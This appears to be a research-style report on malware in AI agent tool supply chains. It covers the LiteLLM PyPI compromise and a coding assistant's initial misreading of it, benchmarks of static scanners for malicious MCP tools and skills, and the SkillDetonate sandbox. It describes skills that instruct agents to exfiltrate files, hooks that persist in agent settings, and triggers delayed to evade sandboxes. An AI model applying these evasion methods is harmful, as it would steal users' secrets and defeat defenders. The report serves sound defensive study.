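Accounts also differ on whether installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says that every installation with pip, the standard Python installer, executed it, and Snyk also warns that it could run during installation. StepSecurity (2026), a company that monitors automated build systems, says that nothing ran until Python next started. StepSecurity's version fits the mechanism better. Pip is a Python program that has already started by the time it writes the file to disk,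 so the malware would run during installation only if pip then started another Python process. The difference is small in practice, because people usually install a Python package in order to run Python.

### Whether the child process was detached

The child started as a normal child process in its parent's session and process group, so it wasn't detached by the definitions used so far, although StepSecurity calls it a "detached subprocess". The line of code that StepSecurity prints uses Python's ordinary command for starting a program without waiting for it, and has no option that would give the child its own session. The child would become an orphan only when the parent exited.

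On McMahon's laptop, the first malicious process would soon have lost its parent if the old MCP server failed again at 10:58. That may have happened, because his assistant found that the server kept failing for lack of an API key and that Cursor kept trying to reconnect. Nobody recorded the process tree, so this can't be checked.

The distinction matters for cleaning up, since a routine that ended the server's whole process group would normally have caught this child.

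Other parts of the attack were better separated from the tool. On Linux, the malware registered a service that would run under systemd, outside the tool's process tree. The service's script regularly checked the attackers' server for a program to download, and according to StepSecurity it ran that program as a detached process. Snyk reports that the script checked every 5 minutes, while StepSecurity reports about every 50. When Snyk looked, the server was returning links to YouTube videos, but the attackers could have switched to real malware at any time.

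### How the assistant misread the evidence

McMahon's first message to Claude Code described the problem well. He had seen thousands of Python commands, each running a string of encoded text, and they seemed to replicate. The assistant replied that this pattern was "not malware". It said that developer tools often encode code before passing it to Python so that quotation marks and other special characters don't get mangled. It attributed the commands to either an agent caught in a loop or a faulty script.

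The assistant had also looked at the wrong crash. The forced restart at 11:09 had left no diagnostic report, and the assistant based its explanation on the report from an earlier shutdown at 01:36. That report listed 162 running processes, 21 of them Python. Fourteen of the Python processes were orphans, meaning their parent processes had exited, and they were waiting for input that would never come. They were in two batches of seven, one of which was about 38 hours old.

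These orphans, including the younger batch, can't have come from the malicious release, because the report predates the 10:52 upload by more than nine hours. They seem to have been ordinary, unnoticed leftovers from developer tools.

The assistant's link between the leftover processes and the crash was also weaker than it sounded. It cited the name of an internal Python function from the report, which shows that a process was running code passed to it as text, but not what the text was or whether anyone had encoded it. The assistant took those details from McMahon's description of the later crash. A few messages later, it wrote that all 21 Python processes had been orphans, although its own first count was 14.

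McMahon typed in the few legible characters of the encoded text from a photo he had taken of the screen before restarting. They decoded to two lines that load standard Python modules for starting other programs and handling temporary files. Many harmless scripts begin the same way as this malware. The assistant took the lines as support for its theory and called a runaway Claude Code session "almost certainly" the cause.

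When McMahon objected that the 01:36 shutdown was probably a separate event, the assistant offered a second innocent explanation, that a Cursor update had shut down badly and left Python processes multiplying. Its timeline showed that the MCP server had downloaded LiteLLM and dozens of other packages at 10:58, just before the surge in processes. This download was the decisive clue, but the assistant did not pursue it.

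FutureSearch says it took "some healthy skepticism" to get the assistant to look for malice. The assistant's guesses were reasonable, because most encoded Python commands and orphaned processes on a developer's laptop are harmless. The attack looked like these harmless cases in both respects. An alarm for every orphaned Python process would have gone off on this laptop even before the attack.

### What settled the matter

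The assistant found the answer when it searched the installed packages for the encoded text from the photograph instead of reasoning about what the processes looked like. The text was in litellm_init.pth, and the first line of that file matched what McMahon had seen on his screen.

Cursor's log then showed that the file had arrived with LiteLLM, which uvx downloaded for the MCP server at 10:58, about a minute before the processes began to multiply. McMahon's own project on the same laptop used an older LiteLLM, restricted to versions below 1.77.3, and was unaffected.

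The package's manifest, which lists every file in the package with its checksum, included litellm_init.pth, so the file had come with the package rather than from tampering on the laptop. Someone had uploaded the version to PyPI at 10:52, but LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching release.

As a last check, McMahon asked the assistant to download the package again inside an isolated container, without running it. The new copy contained the same 34,628-byte file, which confirmed that the problem was not limited to his machine.

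This evidence came from files and logs, not the process table. The processes were a sign that something was wrong, but they weren't enough to identify it. Most of the files and logs would have been there even if the laptop had never slowed down.

### Catching a version that did not multiply

McMahon says in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* that the fork bomb was the only sign of the malware he would have noticed. The timing of the warning supports this. Version 1.82.7 had been on PyPI for 13 minutes longer than 1.82.8, but FutureSearch added it to the warning only at 12:30, after the fork bomb in 1.82.8 had exposed the attack. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* states, however, that the company's automated tools blocked both versions within seconds of publication. If so, that protected Sonatype's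 customers, but the public warning still came from someone whose laptop had crashed.

Even if the malware had been quieter, a record of parent and child processes would have shown a Python process under the MCP server. That alone means little, because McMahon's legitimate MCP servers also had child processes. The commands further down the process tree were more unusual. According to StepSecurity, the malware used standard programs to list the environment variables, encrypt the data it had collected and upload the result. It's hard to think of a reason for a research tool to do all that when it starts.

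File reads are probably the best evidence of theft. The malware went through SSH keys, logins for several cloud services, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. A legitimate tool might need one of these, but probably none needs them all, so a rule that counts how many kinds of secret one process opens could flag malware that was not previously known. An alert would have protected the secrets only if something also stopped the process before it sent them off.

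On Linux, the new service would have been easy to spot. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) lists the paths of the service file and its script, which defenders can search for. The malware named the service "System Telemetry Service", so someone skimming a list of services might overlook it, but an alert for any newly created service doesn't depend on the name. Such an alert would not have helped a Mac user, and it could easily have come too late, because the malware was stealing credentials at the same time.

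Blocking network connections offered the best chance of preventing the theft. StepSecurity ran the package on a build machine with a monitor that recorded connections without blocking them. Within seconds of a program importing LiteLLM, the monitor logged two unexpected connections, one to the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on rented servers, and one to the attackers' domain. StepSecurity says that its customers would have been safe if they allowed only approved destinations. It sells the product that enforces this, but the reasoning is sound. A list of known bad addresses would have been much less useful, because the attackers had registered the domain only the day before, according to Snyk, and had chosen a name that resembled LiteLLM's.

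McMahon did get a warning of this sort. As his laptop was freezing, a message asked him to give Cursor network access. On a machine that was working normally, many people would have clicked "allow", since they trust Cursor and use it every day.

Checks before installation had less evidence of the attack. Whoever built the package had listed the malicious file with its correct checksum, so a tool that verified checksums would have accepted it. Snyk concludes that the file could be caught at installation only by looking for start-up files that launch other programs or contain encoded code, and that no widely used pip add-on did this automatically.

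### How many people received it

Published sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch says 46 minutes and that PyPI blocked the package at 11:25. Neither figure can be right, because McMahon's test downloaded the package at 11:58. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Counting from the 10:39 upload, the first report would have come at 11:58, when McMahon sent his email, and the block at about 13:11.

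The download counts also differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes it examined, about 32,500 of them of version 1.82.8. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither number is a count of victims, because one automated build system can download a package many times in an hour, and 1.82.7 did nothing unless a program imported the infected module. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) later reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations.

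Most people who received the malware got it because their software accepted any new version. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version each time. LiteLLM says the software that could have pulled in a malicious version includes agent frameworks and MCP servers. Users of its official Docker image were safe because the image fixes the version of each dependency.

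PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and checksum of every dependency, and a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. Either would have protected McMahon. FutureSearch chose to move its MCP server off users' machines, so a bad dependency can no longer read a user's files, although it can still do harm on the company's server.

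### The same trick in October

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that it also ran whenever Python started, whether or not a program used LiteLLM. One start-up file launched a credential stealer. Another started a background process that repeated the theft every hour and downloaded further code to run.

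This time the package came from LiteLLM's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company had accidentally made public in May and never revoked. With it, the attackers eventually obtained the GitHub access of the organisation's owner and two engineers, and used the engineers' accounts to start and approve the release. After the March attack, FutureSearch had argued that tying uploads to the official release process would have prevented it. LiteLLM had since adopted that measure, but it could not stop attackers who controlled the process. Comparing the package with the public source code still revealed the tampering. Singh found that the code marked as 1.107.0 on GitHub listed its version as 1.108.0, and that no public version of the code contained the malicious files.

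LiteLLM noticed the release after about 80 minutes, and PyPI had blocked it by 13:23, an hour and 43 minutes after publication. By then people had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they could use.

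A three-day cooldown would have kept out both the March and October releases, but it works only if somebody else finds the malware within those three days. In March, that happened because the malware had a bug.

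## The MalTool test of code scanners

A marketplace with thousands of agent tools can run a static scanner on every upload rather than wait for malware to crash somebody's laptop, as it did in the LiteLLM case. The scanner reads a tool's files without running them, so it can check the tool before the tool does any harm. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on thousands of malicious and harmless tools. Each scanner missed many of the malicious tools, flagged many of the harmless ones, or did both.

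### The tools and the scanners

Language models wrote the malicious code for the test, and an automatic check ran each sample to confirm it did the intended harm. The samples cover 13 behaviours. Five steal or misuse private data, for example by sending files to an outside server or searching for passwords. Four tamper with what is on the machine by deleting files or database records, adding false records, or downloading a program. The other four tie up the processor or graphics card, delay the tool's answer, or encrypt files.

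The test used 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour, that perform only the harmful behaviour. It also used 5,727 real tools from public directories, and the researchers had added one harmful behaviour to each. These altered tools still do their advertised job, so they are closer to the working tools with remote shells from September and October 2025. The researchers ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and both the original function and the added behaviour worked in every case.

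To measure false alarms, the researchers left another 4,846 real tools unaltered. These came from 1,147 repositories, project folders that often hold several tools. The scanners judge a whole repository at a time, so the false-positive rate is the share of harmless repositories they flag.

VirusTotal runs a file through many antivirus engines, and Hu and colleagues counted an alarm from any engine as a detection. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for insecure or suspicious patterns. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup were made for agent tools and use a language model to help assess the code. The researchers also scored a combination that flags a tool if any of the six scanners flags it.

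The table gives averages over the 13 behaviours and over all 1,147 repositories, calculated from the separate rates in the paper. The brackets show the lowest and highest rates among 11 categories of harmless tools, such as search or databases.

| Scanner | Standalone tools missed | Standalone CPU-hijacking tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
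| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 8% | 14% | 63% (51–82%) |
| Semgrep | 99% | 98% | 57% | 17% (8–27%) |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 96% | 63% | 38% (22–47%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 100% | 63% | 0.6% (0–2%) |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 100% | 63% | 36% (26–59%) |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 8% | 66% (51–82%) |

### What the scanners reacted to

VirusTotal caught 4 of the 2,600 malicious tools it was given, partly because the researchers built the test from new code, and antivirus engines are best at recognising malware that somebody has seen before. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, found that VirusTotal caught 21.6% of 3,944 malicious skills, most of them written for the test, but 87.9% of the 703 that attackers had published. Most of the published skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal recognised the files. The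 MalTool result is therefore a reason to expect that VirusTotal may well miss new code, but it is a poor guide to how well VirusTotal detects campaigns that reuse old malware.

Bandit scored well in the CPU column, but it also flagged more than half the harmless repositories in every category. It is designed to point programmers to insecure code, which it finds nearly everywhere. It didn't run any of the code, so it can't have measured processor load. It must have matched something else in those samples, but the paper doesn't report what.

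The same doubt applies to all the results for altered tools. The combination missed 26% of standalone tools but only 8% of altered ones, although hiding malicious code in a real tool should make it harder to find. Hu and colleagues suggest that the scanners were often reacting to the harmless code around it, and that some malicious code stands out more among ordinary code than on its own.

Neither explanation fits Semgrep's results on file encryption. It missed 99% of the standalone encryption tools but only 0.5% of the real tools with encryption code added. The surrounding code can't explain the difference, because Semgrep flagged only 17% of harmless repositories. Perhaps the step that inserted the encryption code also added a pattern that Semgrep looks for.

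Cisco's scanner flagged 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories. It caught at least 93% of the standalone tools that sent data or files to a server, used stolen credentials or downloaded a program, all of which contact a network address. It missed at least 91% of the standalone tools for each of the other nine behaviours, including all 100 that hijacked the CPU. When the CPU-hijacking code was inside a real tool, the scanner missed 90%. It would probably miss a hidden process that used the CPU without contacting a network address.

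The combination had the highest accuracy in the test, 81%, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 86%, because malicious tools made up 86% of the items used to calculate accuracy. The combination flagged 92% of the altered tools and 66% of the harmless repositories, so it was only 1.4 times as likely to flag an altered tool as a harmless repository.

### Other tests in 2026

Other researchers have found a similar trade-off with skills. The best of the 12 scanner configurations that Guo and colleagues tried caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner (a separate product from its MCP Scanner) caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model made it catch fewer malicious skills and flag more harmless ones. OSS-Detect-Backdoor,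 another scanner, raised more alerts on average per harmless skill than per malicious one.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their own detectors on skills from some collections and tested them on skills from others. The strongest detector caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, rates close to those of the MalTool combination. It did far better when the training and test skills came from the same collections, presumably because it had partly learned what each collection looks like.

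A scanner's results also vary a lot between tests. In Guo and colleagues' test, Tencent's scanner caught 87% of malicious skills and flagged 15.5% of harmless ones, much better than in the MalTool test. The two tests used different samples, and the scanner may have run on a different language model. It's safer to compare scanners within one test than to treat any of these numbers as a property of the product.

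Detection also depends on the type of harm. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) pairs each malicious skill with a harmless twin. Cisco's scanner caught all the skills that sent data out, but it let through half of those that made destructive changes and all of those that switched off safeguards. Another scanner, SkillSpector, missed only one of the skills that switched off safeguards, but it also held back between 47% and 88% of the harmless twins in four categories.

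### What an alert is worth when malicious tools are rare

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 repositories, one of them malicious. The marketplace uses a scanner with a false-positive rate of 65% and a false-negative rate of 8%, roughly the combination's rates on real tools. The scanner flags about 649 of the 999 harmless repositories and has a 92% chance of flagging the malicious one. Reviewers therefore get about 650 alerts, of which at most one is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 100 hours.

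In general, the chance that an alert is real is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of tools that are malicious, m is the false-negative rate and f is the false-positive rate. In the example this comes to about 1 in 700. It was 1 in 1,000 before anybody ran the scanner, so the alert has added very little. For a repository that the scanner doesn't flag, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,400.

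The result depends heavily on p, and several groups have tried to measure it. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious, then ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. The registries later removed all 157.

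*MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills among about 150,000 from seven registries, or 0.27%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a much higher rate, 1.9%, in February. Nearly all their skills came from ClawHub, which attackers were flooding at the time, and they counted a malicious skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name.

The next table applies the formula to these shares. It compares the combination, at the rates in the example, with Cisco's MCP Scanner, which caught 37% of the altered tools. The error rates come from MCP servers and the shares from skills, so the results are only rough estimates.

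| Share of tools that are malicious | False alarms per malicious tool caught, all six combined | False alarms per malicious tool caught, Cisco MCP Scanner alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 710 | 16 |
| 0.16% | 440 | 10 |
| 0.27% | 260 | 6 |
| 1.9% | 36 | 1 |

A marketplace could live with the last column, but it would be missing nearly two thirds of the malicious tools.

All the measured shares are minimums. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged that 93% contained triggers that had not gone off during the skill's 60-second run. If that held for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, about 4% of the collection would be malicious instead of 0.16%. The same paper also found that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but that reviewers didn't confirm were harmless, such as tools for testing a company's own security, which is hard to reconcile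 with that estimate. The true share is probably between 0.16% and 4%, and even at 4% the combination would raise about 17 false alarms for each malicious tool it caught.

The share can also jump from week to week, because a few attackers upload most of the malicious skills. One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and two accounts uploaded 569 of the 703 published samples in Guo and colleagues' collection.

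Liu and colleagues also checked Cisco's Skill Scanner against their collection and found that at most 1.1% of its alerts could have been correct. The scanner flagged a standard Python function for compiling search patterns as attempted code injection because the function's name contains "compile". It also flagged example commands in documentation and made-up passwords in test files, and classified routine clean-up of temporary files as destructive.

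*After the Party* (2026) reports that the three scanners in OpenClaw's skill registry disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. The scanner based on a language model labelled one skill "malicious" and 22,862 "suspicious", about a third of the total, so users will soon start to ignore the "suspicious" label.

### Why reading the main function misses hidden work

The function that the agent calls is often the wrong place to look for hidden background work. A reviewer without a scanner will usually start there, reasonably, because that is where the tool does its job.

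The function still gives the right answer, and the malicious part can be tiny. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a popular presentation skill that was 98.3% identical to the original. Someone had added three lines instructing the agent to run a backup script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The copy still made presentations, so it would have passed a check of that function.

The harmful code may also start somewhere else, such as in the start-up code, as in the malicious PyPI servers, or in a file that Python runs automatically, as in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Finding all the functions that an agent can call is also hard. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a study of how data moves through MCP servers, examined 200 projects by hand and found many ways of registering a tool, most of which existing analysis programs don't recognise. It also found that a tool's logic is rarely in one short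 stretch of code. The study looked for security flaws rather than malware, but a reviewer tracing hidden behaviour has to follow the same paths through the code.

Some code runs without any tool call. Several agent applications have hooks, which are commands that the application runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Guo and colleagues describe a published skill called project-init whose set-up script added a hook to Claude Code's settings. Every new session then downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

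*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tests scanners on attacks of this sort, with 40 malicious bundles that used hooks and 40 harmless ones. Semgrep caught 19 of the malicious bundles, a set of rules called HookPolicy caught 20, and the antivirus program Defender caught none. The three combined missed 19. None of them flagged a harmless bundle, but those bundles were artificial and deliberately low-risk, so this is weak evidence of how often the scanners would raise false alarms on real ones.

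Scanners also can't read code that isn't in the tool yet. The better-polymarket skill fetched its remote shell from the attacker's server, and the npm server from September 2025 got its backdoor in an update. The static scanner built for *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) caught 93% of skills with code for sending data out, but only 8 of 29 that downloaded a script and ran it, because those skills contained less code to read.

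Even a reviewer who finds the line that starts a thread or a process has little evidence of malice, since harmless tools do the same. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions and found that the harmless ones also started subprocesses, searched through folders and contacted outside servers. On the measurements that best separated harmless from malicious sessions, the typical session of each kind looked the same, and the two kinds differed only in their extreme values.

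This makes the choice of harmless samples important. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a scanner that flagged none of 270 harmless skills, but the researchers had generated those skills themselves. They acknowledge that real skills, which routinely start interpreters and use the network, would be a harder test. A rule against starting processes could raise no false alarms on samples that rarely start them, but flag too many harmless skills in a marketplace to be useful.

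Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with deletion. Their scanner detected none of the 11 skills that destroyed files, because those skills used the same commands as ordinary clean-up scripts. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know which files a script deletes and why.

### What MalTool did not test

MalTool placed the harmful code near the beginning of each tool's entry function, before any branch, so that it would run on every call. Anyone reading that function would have seen the code. The test therefore measures whether scanners notice hidden side effects, but not whether they notice work that continues in the background.

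None of the 13 behaviours required code to keep running after the tool call ended. A CPU-hijacking sample had to keep the processor busy for more than five seconds. A delaying sample had to hold up the answer for at least a minute, which is nearly the opposite of background work. Some samples may well have used threads or child processes, but the results don't list those samples separately.

It isn't clear how the scanners would have done if the malicious code had been outside the entry function. Bandit and Semgrep search source files for patterns, and a suspicious line looks much the same in a start-up routine as in an entry function. But a scanner that follows data from the entry function could miss the start-up routine entirely, so MalTool's results are probably too favourable for that kind of scanner.

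No scanner test seems to report results separately for threads, child processes or detached processes yet. Guo and colleagues come close by reporting reverse shells and persistence separately. The version of Cisco's Skill Scanner with only fixed rules caught 70.5% of the reverse shells, compared with 35.6% of all malicious skills. The higher rate is encouraging, but it covers every reverse shell in the collection, however the skill started it. Their sandbox recorded the child processes of each generated sample, so they may already have the data for a finer breakdown.

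The SkillsMetric scanner caught 7 of 11 skills that set up persistence and 4 of 6 that wasted the machine's resources, a group that includes fork bombs. With so few samples, one more or one fewer detection would change the percentages a lot. Chen and colleagues did not test code with a delayed trigger as a separate category.

### What scanning is still good for

Scanning is still worthwhile, partly because it is fast. The SkillsMetric scanner processed 142 skills a second when it read only their main instruction files, whereas a language model needs about a second for each skill. Chen and colleagues propose scanning everything first and sending only the unclear cases to a model, which they estimate would cut the cost about fiftyfold. However, a malicious skill that the scanner scores as safe would never reach the model.

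Scanners also catch simple cases before they do harm. The 85 skills from the single publisher in Liu and colleagues' study had 26 lines in common, so one simple rule would have caught them all. VirusTotal's result on published skills shows the value of recognising known malware. False alarms can also be kept to a manageable level. The MalSkills scanner flagged 620 of the roughly 150,000 skills it scanned, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those, so nearly two out of three alerts were real, though the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

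But scanning misses too much to be the main defence. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best existing static scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. A language model used to check whether a skill would do something unsafe during an ordinary task did better.

Hu and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a scanner compares a tool's purpose with what its code does. A weather tool has no reason to read SSH keys, even if the code that reads them looks ordinary. The best evidence for this idea comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that 115 of their 157 malicious skills (73%) did something that nobody could have guessed from the description. However, they established this partly by running the skills, and a scanner that only reads the code would have less information.

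The comparison also depends on the quality of the description. SkillsMetric includes a simple version of the comparison, but Chen and colleagues gave it the lowest weight in the final score because the descriptions of harmless skills were so inconsistent. Many honest programmers don't write down everything their tool does. Attackers can exploit the reliance on descriptions by presenting harmful behaviour as a feature, as the README of the malicious PyPI servers did.

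## SkillDetonate: running a skill in a sandbox before it is installed

A marketplace or user can run a skill in a sandbox before installing it and record what it does. Security analysts call this detonation and have long used it on ordinary malware. It is a promising way to find hidden background work, because a child process must go through the kernel to open a password file, no matter which function started the process or how harmless the code looks. But the sandbox can record only what happens during the test, and hidden work can start later.

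In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe SkillDetonate, a system that runs agent skills in a sandbox before they are installed. They built it after finding that disguised malicious skills usually got past the static scanners they tried.

### What the sandbox records

SkillDetonate classifies a skill as "malicious" or "safe". It starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and runs an ordinary coding agent inside. The agent loads the skill, follows its instructions and runs its scripts, as it would on a user's machine. Ji and colleagues used the open-source agent opencode with a DeepSeek model, but a defender can use another agent. The verdict depends on what the processes in the container do, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

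SkillDetonate records the system calls of every process and thread in the container with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. A child process starts in its parent's container and stays there even if the parent exits or the child moves to its own session, so the record includes orphaned and detached processes.

Another component controls access to files using FUSE, a Linux facility that lets an ordinary program answer other programs' requests for files. When a process opens one of the skill's own files, it gets the real contents. If it opens a file the defender has listed as sensitive, such as an SSH key, it gets a marker (a made-up label like "#data7"), so the real secret never enters the test. All other files appear not to exist.

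SkillDetonate then tracks where the marked data goes. If the agent reads the file, the marker enters the model's text. The model never receives the secret itself, so if it later writes "#data7" into a command, that part of the command must have come from the sensitive file. Outside the agent, SkillDetonate uses the recorded system calls to build a graph of processes and files. Once a process reads a marked file, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked too. SkillDetonate also follows individual values inside a process, to catch code that reads a secret, encodes it and sends it without first writing it to a file.

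SkillDetonate judges the skill by checking this record against two rules. The confidentiality rule forbids sending marked data to a network address outside an approved list. The integrity rule lets a skill write only to approved folders, such as its own, and forbids it to install or run programs from untrusted sources. The integrity rule should work well against persistence, because a skill that installs a permanent service normally has to write a file outside its own folder. That write breaks the rule immediately, even if the service would not start until the next day.

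Some skills create new instructions while they run. SkillDetonate watches for instruction files that appear in the skill's folder and passes them to the same agent session, which follows them as it does the skill's original instructions.

### A credential's path from a file to the network

A weather skill might leave behind a child process that copies the user's cloud login. SkillDetonate uses a marker in place of a real login, so the test is harmless.

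1. The agent runs the skill's script. The script starts a child process without waiting for it, prints "7 °C" and exits.
2. The child, now an orphan, opens the file that should contain the cloud login. The file component returns "#data7" and records the read.
3. The child compresses what it has read and saves the result in the skill's folder. The text "#data7" no longer appears in the new file, but SkillDetonate marks the file because a process that had read marked data wrote it.
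4. The child starts an upload program, which reads the compressed file and connects to an address that isn't on the approved list.
5. SkillDetonate traces the connection back through the upload program, the compressed file and the child process to the login file, and reports a leak.

The agent's transcript still contains only "7 °C". SkillDetonate would have caught the leak even if the child process had encrypted the data, because it did not need to find the secret in the network traffic. SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox from Permiso, instead intercepts encrypted traffic inside the sandbox and decrypts it for inspection, according to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026).

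SkillDetonate's file marking is crude. If a harmless backup script reads a key and then writes a log, SkillDetonate marks the log even if it doesn't contain the key. This causes a false alarm only if the log is then sent to an unapproved address.

Many legitimate skills read a login to send it to the service it belongs to, so a defender who leaves that service off the approved list will get an alert for normal use.

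### What it caught and what it flagged by mistake

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate first on 150 malicious skills from SkillJect, a synthetic benchmark, and then on 622 real malicious skills from the collection that Guo and colleagues assembled. Both tests also included two disguised versions of each skill. They compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's Skill Scanner and with simply asking the same agent whether each skill was malicious.

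| | SkillDetonate | Cisco Skill Scanner | Agent asked for its opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect skills caught, original | 98% | 64% | 55% |
| SkillJect skills caught, disguised | 97% and 95% | 5% and 24% | 52% and 79% |
| Real skills caught, original | 88% | 99% | 84% |
| Real skills caught, disguised | 84% and 91% | 10% and 10% | 79% and 57% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2% | 11% | 14% |
| Average time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |

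On average, SkillDetonate caught 97% of the SkillJect skills and 87% of the real ones. Its advantage over the static scanner is that disguises hardly affect it. It also caught 89% of the SkillJect skills when Ji and colleagues disguised them with another research group's method, which they had not designed the system to handle. But the static scanner did better on the original real skills, by 11 percentage points. Most of those skills used the same fake-prerequisite trick, which suits a scanner that looks for known patterns. A marketplace would do well to use both SkillDetonate and a static scanner.

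The 87% is also a little high because Ji and colleagues tested only skills whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. This excluded 81 of the 703 real skills in Guo and colleagues' collection. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, it would have caught about 78% of the collection. The exclusion probably also left few skills in the test that wait hours or days before acting, because their harm would be hard to reproduce.

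SkillDetonate raised false alarms on three of 150 harmless samples (50 skills in three versions each), a rate of 2%. The samples came from the synthetic benchmark, so the rate could well be higher in a marketplace. If it stayed at 2% and 0.16% of skills were malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed in their collection, reviewers would get about 14 false alarms for each malicious skill caught, compared with an estimated 440 for the six combined scanners in the MalTool test.

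Ji and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the marker tracking, SkillDetonate caught almost as many malicious skills, but it flagged 16% of the harmless ones because it could no longer distinguish a skill that reads a login and uses the network from one that sends the login away. Without the step that carries out newly created instructions, the detection rate fell from 95% to 30% on one of the two sets of disguised skills.

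The 153 seconds per skill are acceptable for a check that runs once. Guo and colleagues write that the major platforms now receive more than 500 new skills a day. One machine could test 500 in about 21 hours.

### Why some malicious skills did nothing

Ji and colleagues looked for the cause of every miss among the real skills. In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no harmful behaviour to record. In others, the skill needed something the sandbox lacked, such as an account, an API key or an attacker's server that was still online. A few runs hit the time limit.

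The most common cause may matter less for hidden background work, because a script can start a child process without the agent's agreement. Agents also usually trust the scripts that come with a skill, according to earlier research cited in *AgentSpy* (2026). The missing environment is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues describe a published skill called Stealth Ops that downloads its second part only on a production machine, with administrator rights and outside working hours. Two other skills in their collection stay inactive until they receive a codeword.

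To reach more of the harmful paths, Ji and colleagues propose training an agent to carry out every branch of a skill's instructions, including those an ordinary agent would refuse or skip. They also suggest a shared test environment with imitation network services and fake credentials. They acknowledge that no sandbox is guaranteed to trigger everything.

### How long the test watches

SkillDetonate runs each skill in one agent session, with a limit of 900 seconds. Ji and colleagues don't describe any recording after the agent finishes. If recording stops when the session ends, SkillDetonate observes a typical skill for about two and a half minutes and misses anything that a process left waiting in the background does later.

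Let W be the watch period, counted from the moment the skill starts running, and D the delay before the hidden work begins. The sandbox can record the work only if

D < W

If the work then takes a further time e before it breaks a rule, such as by opening a connection, the condition becomes D + e < W. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee detection, because the work may also depend on an account or file that the sandbox lacks.

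The table applies this to several sandboxes. Where the watch period is a maximum, the run may end sooner.

| Sandbox | Watch period | Delay of 30 seconds | Delay of 4 minutes | Delay of 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 60 seconds | Recorded | Missed | Missed |
| SkillDetonate, average run | 153 seconds | Recorded | Missed | Missed |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Up to 300 seconds | Recorded | Recorded in a full-length run | Missed |
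| Guo and colleagues | Up to 360 seconds | Recorded | Recorded in a full-length run | Missed |
| SkillDetonate, longest run | 900 seconds | Recorded | Recorded | Missed |

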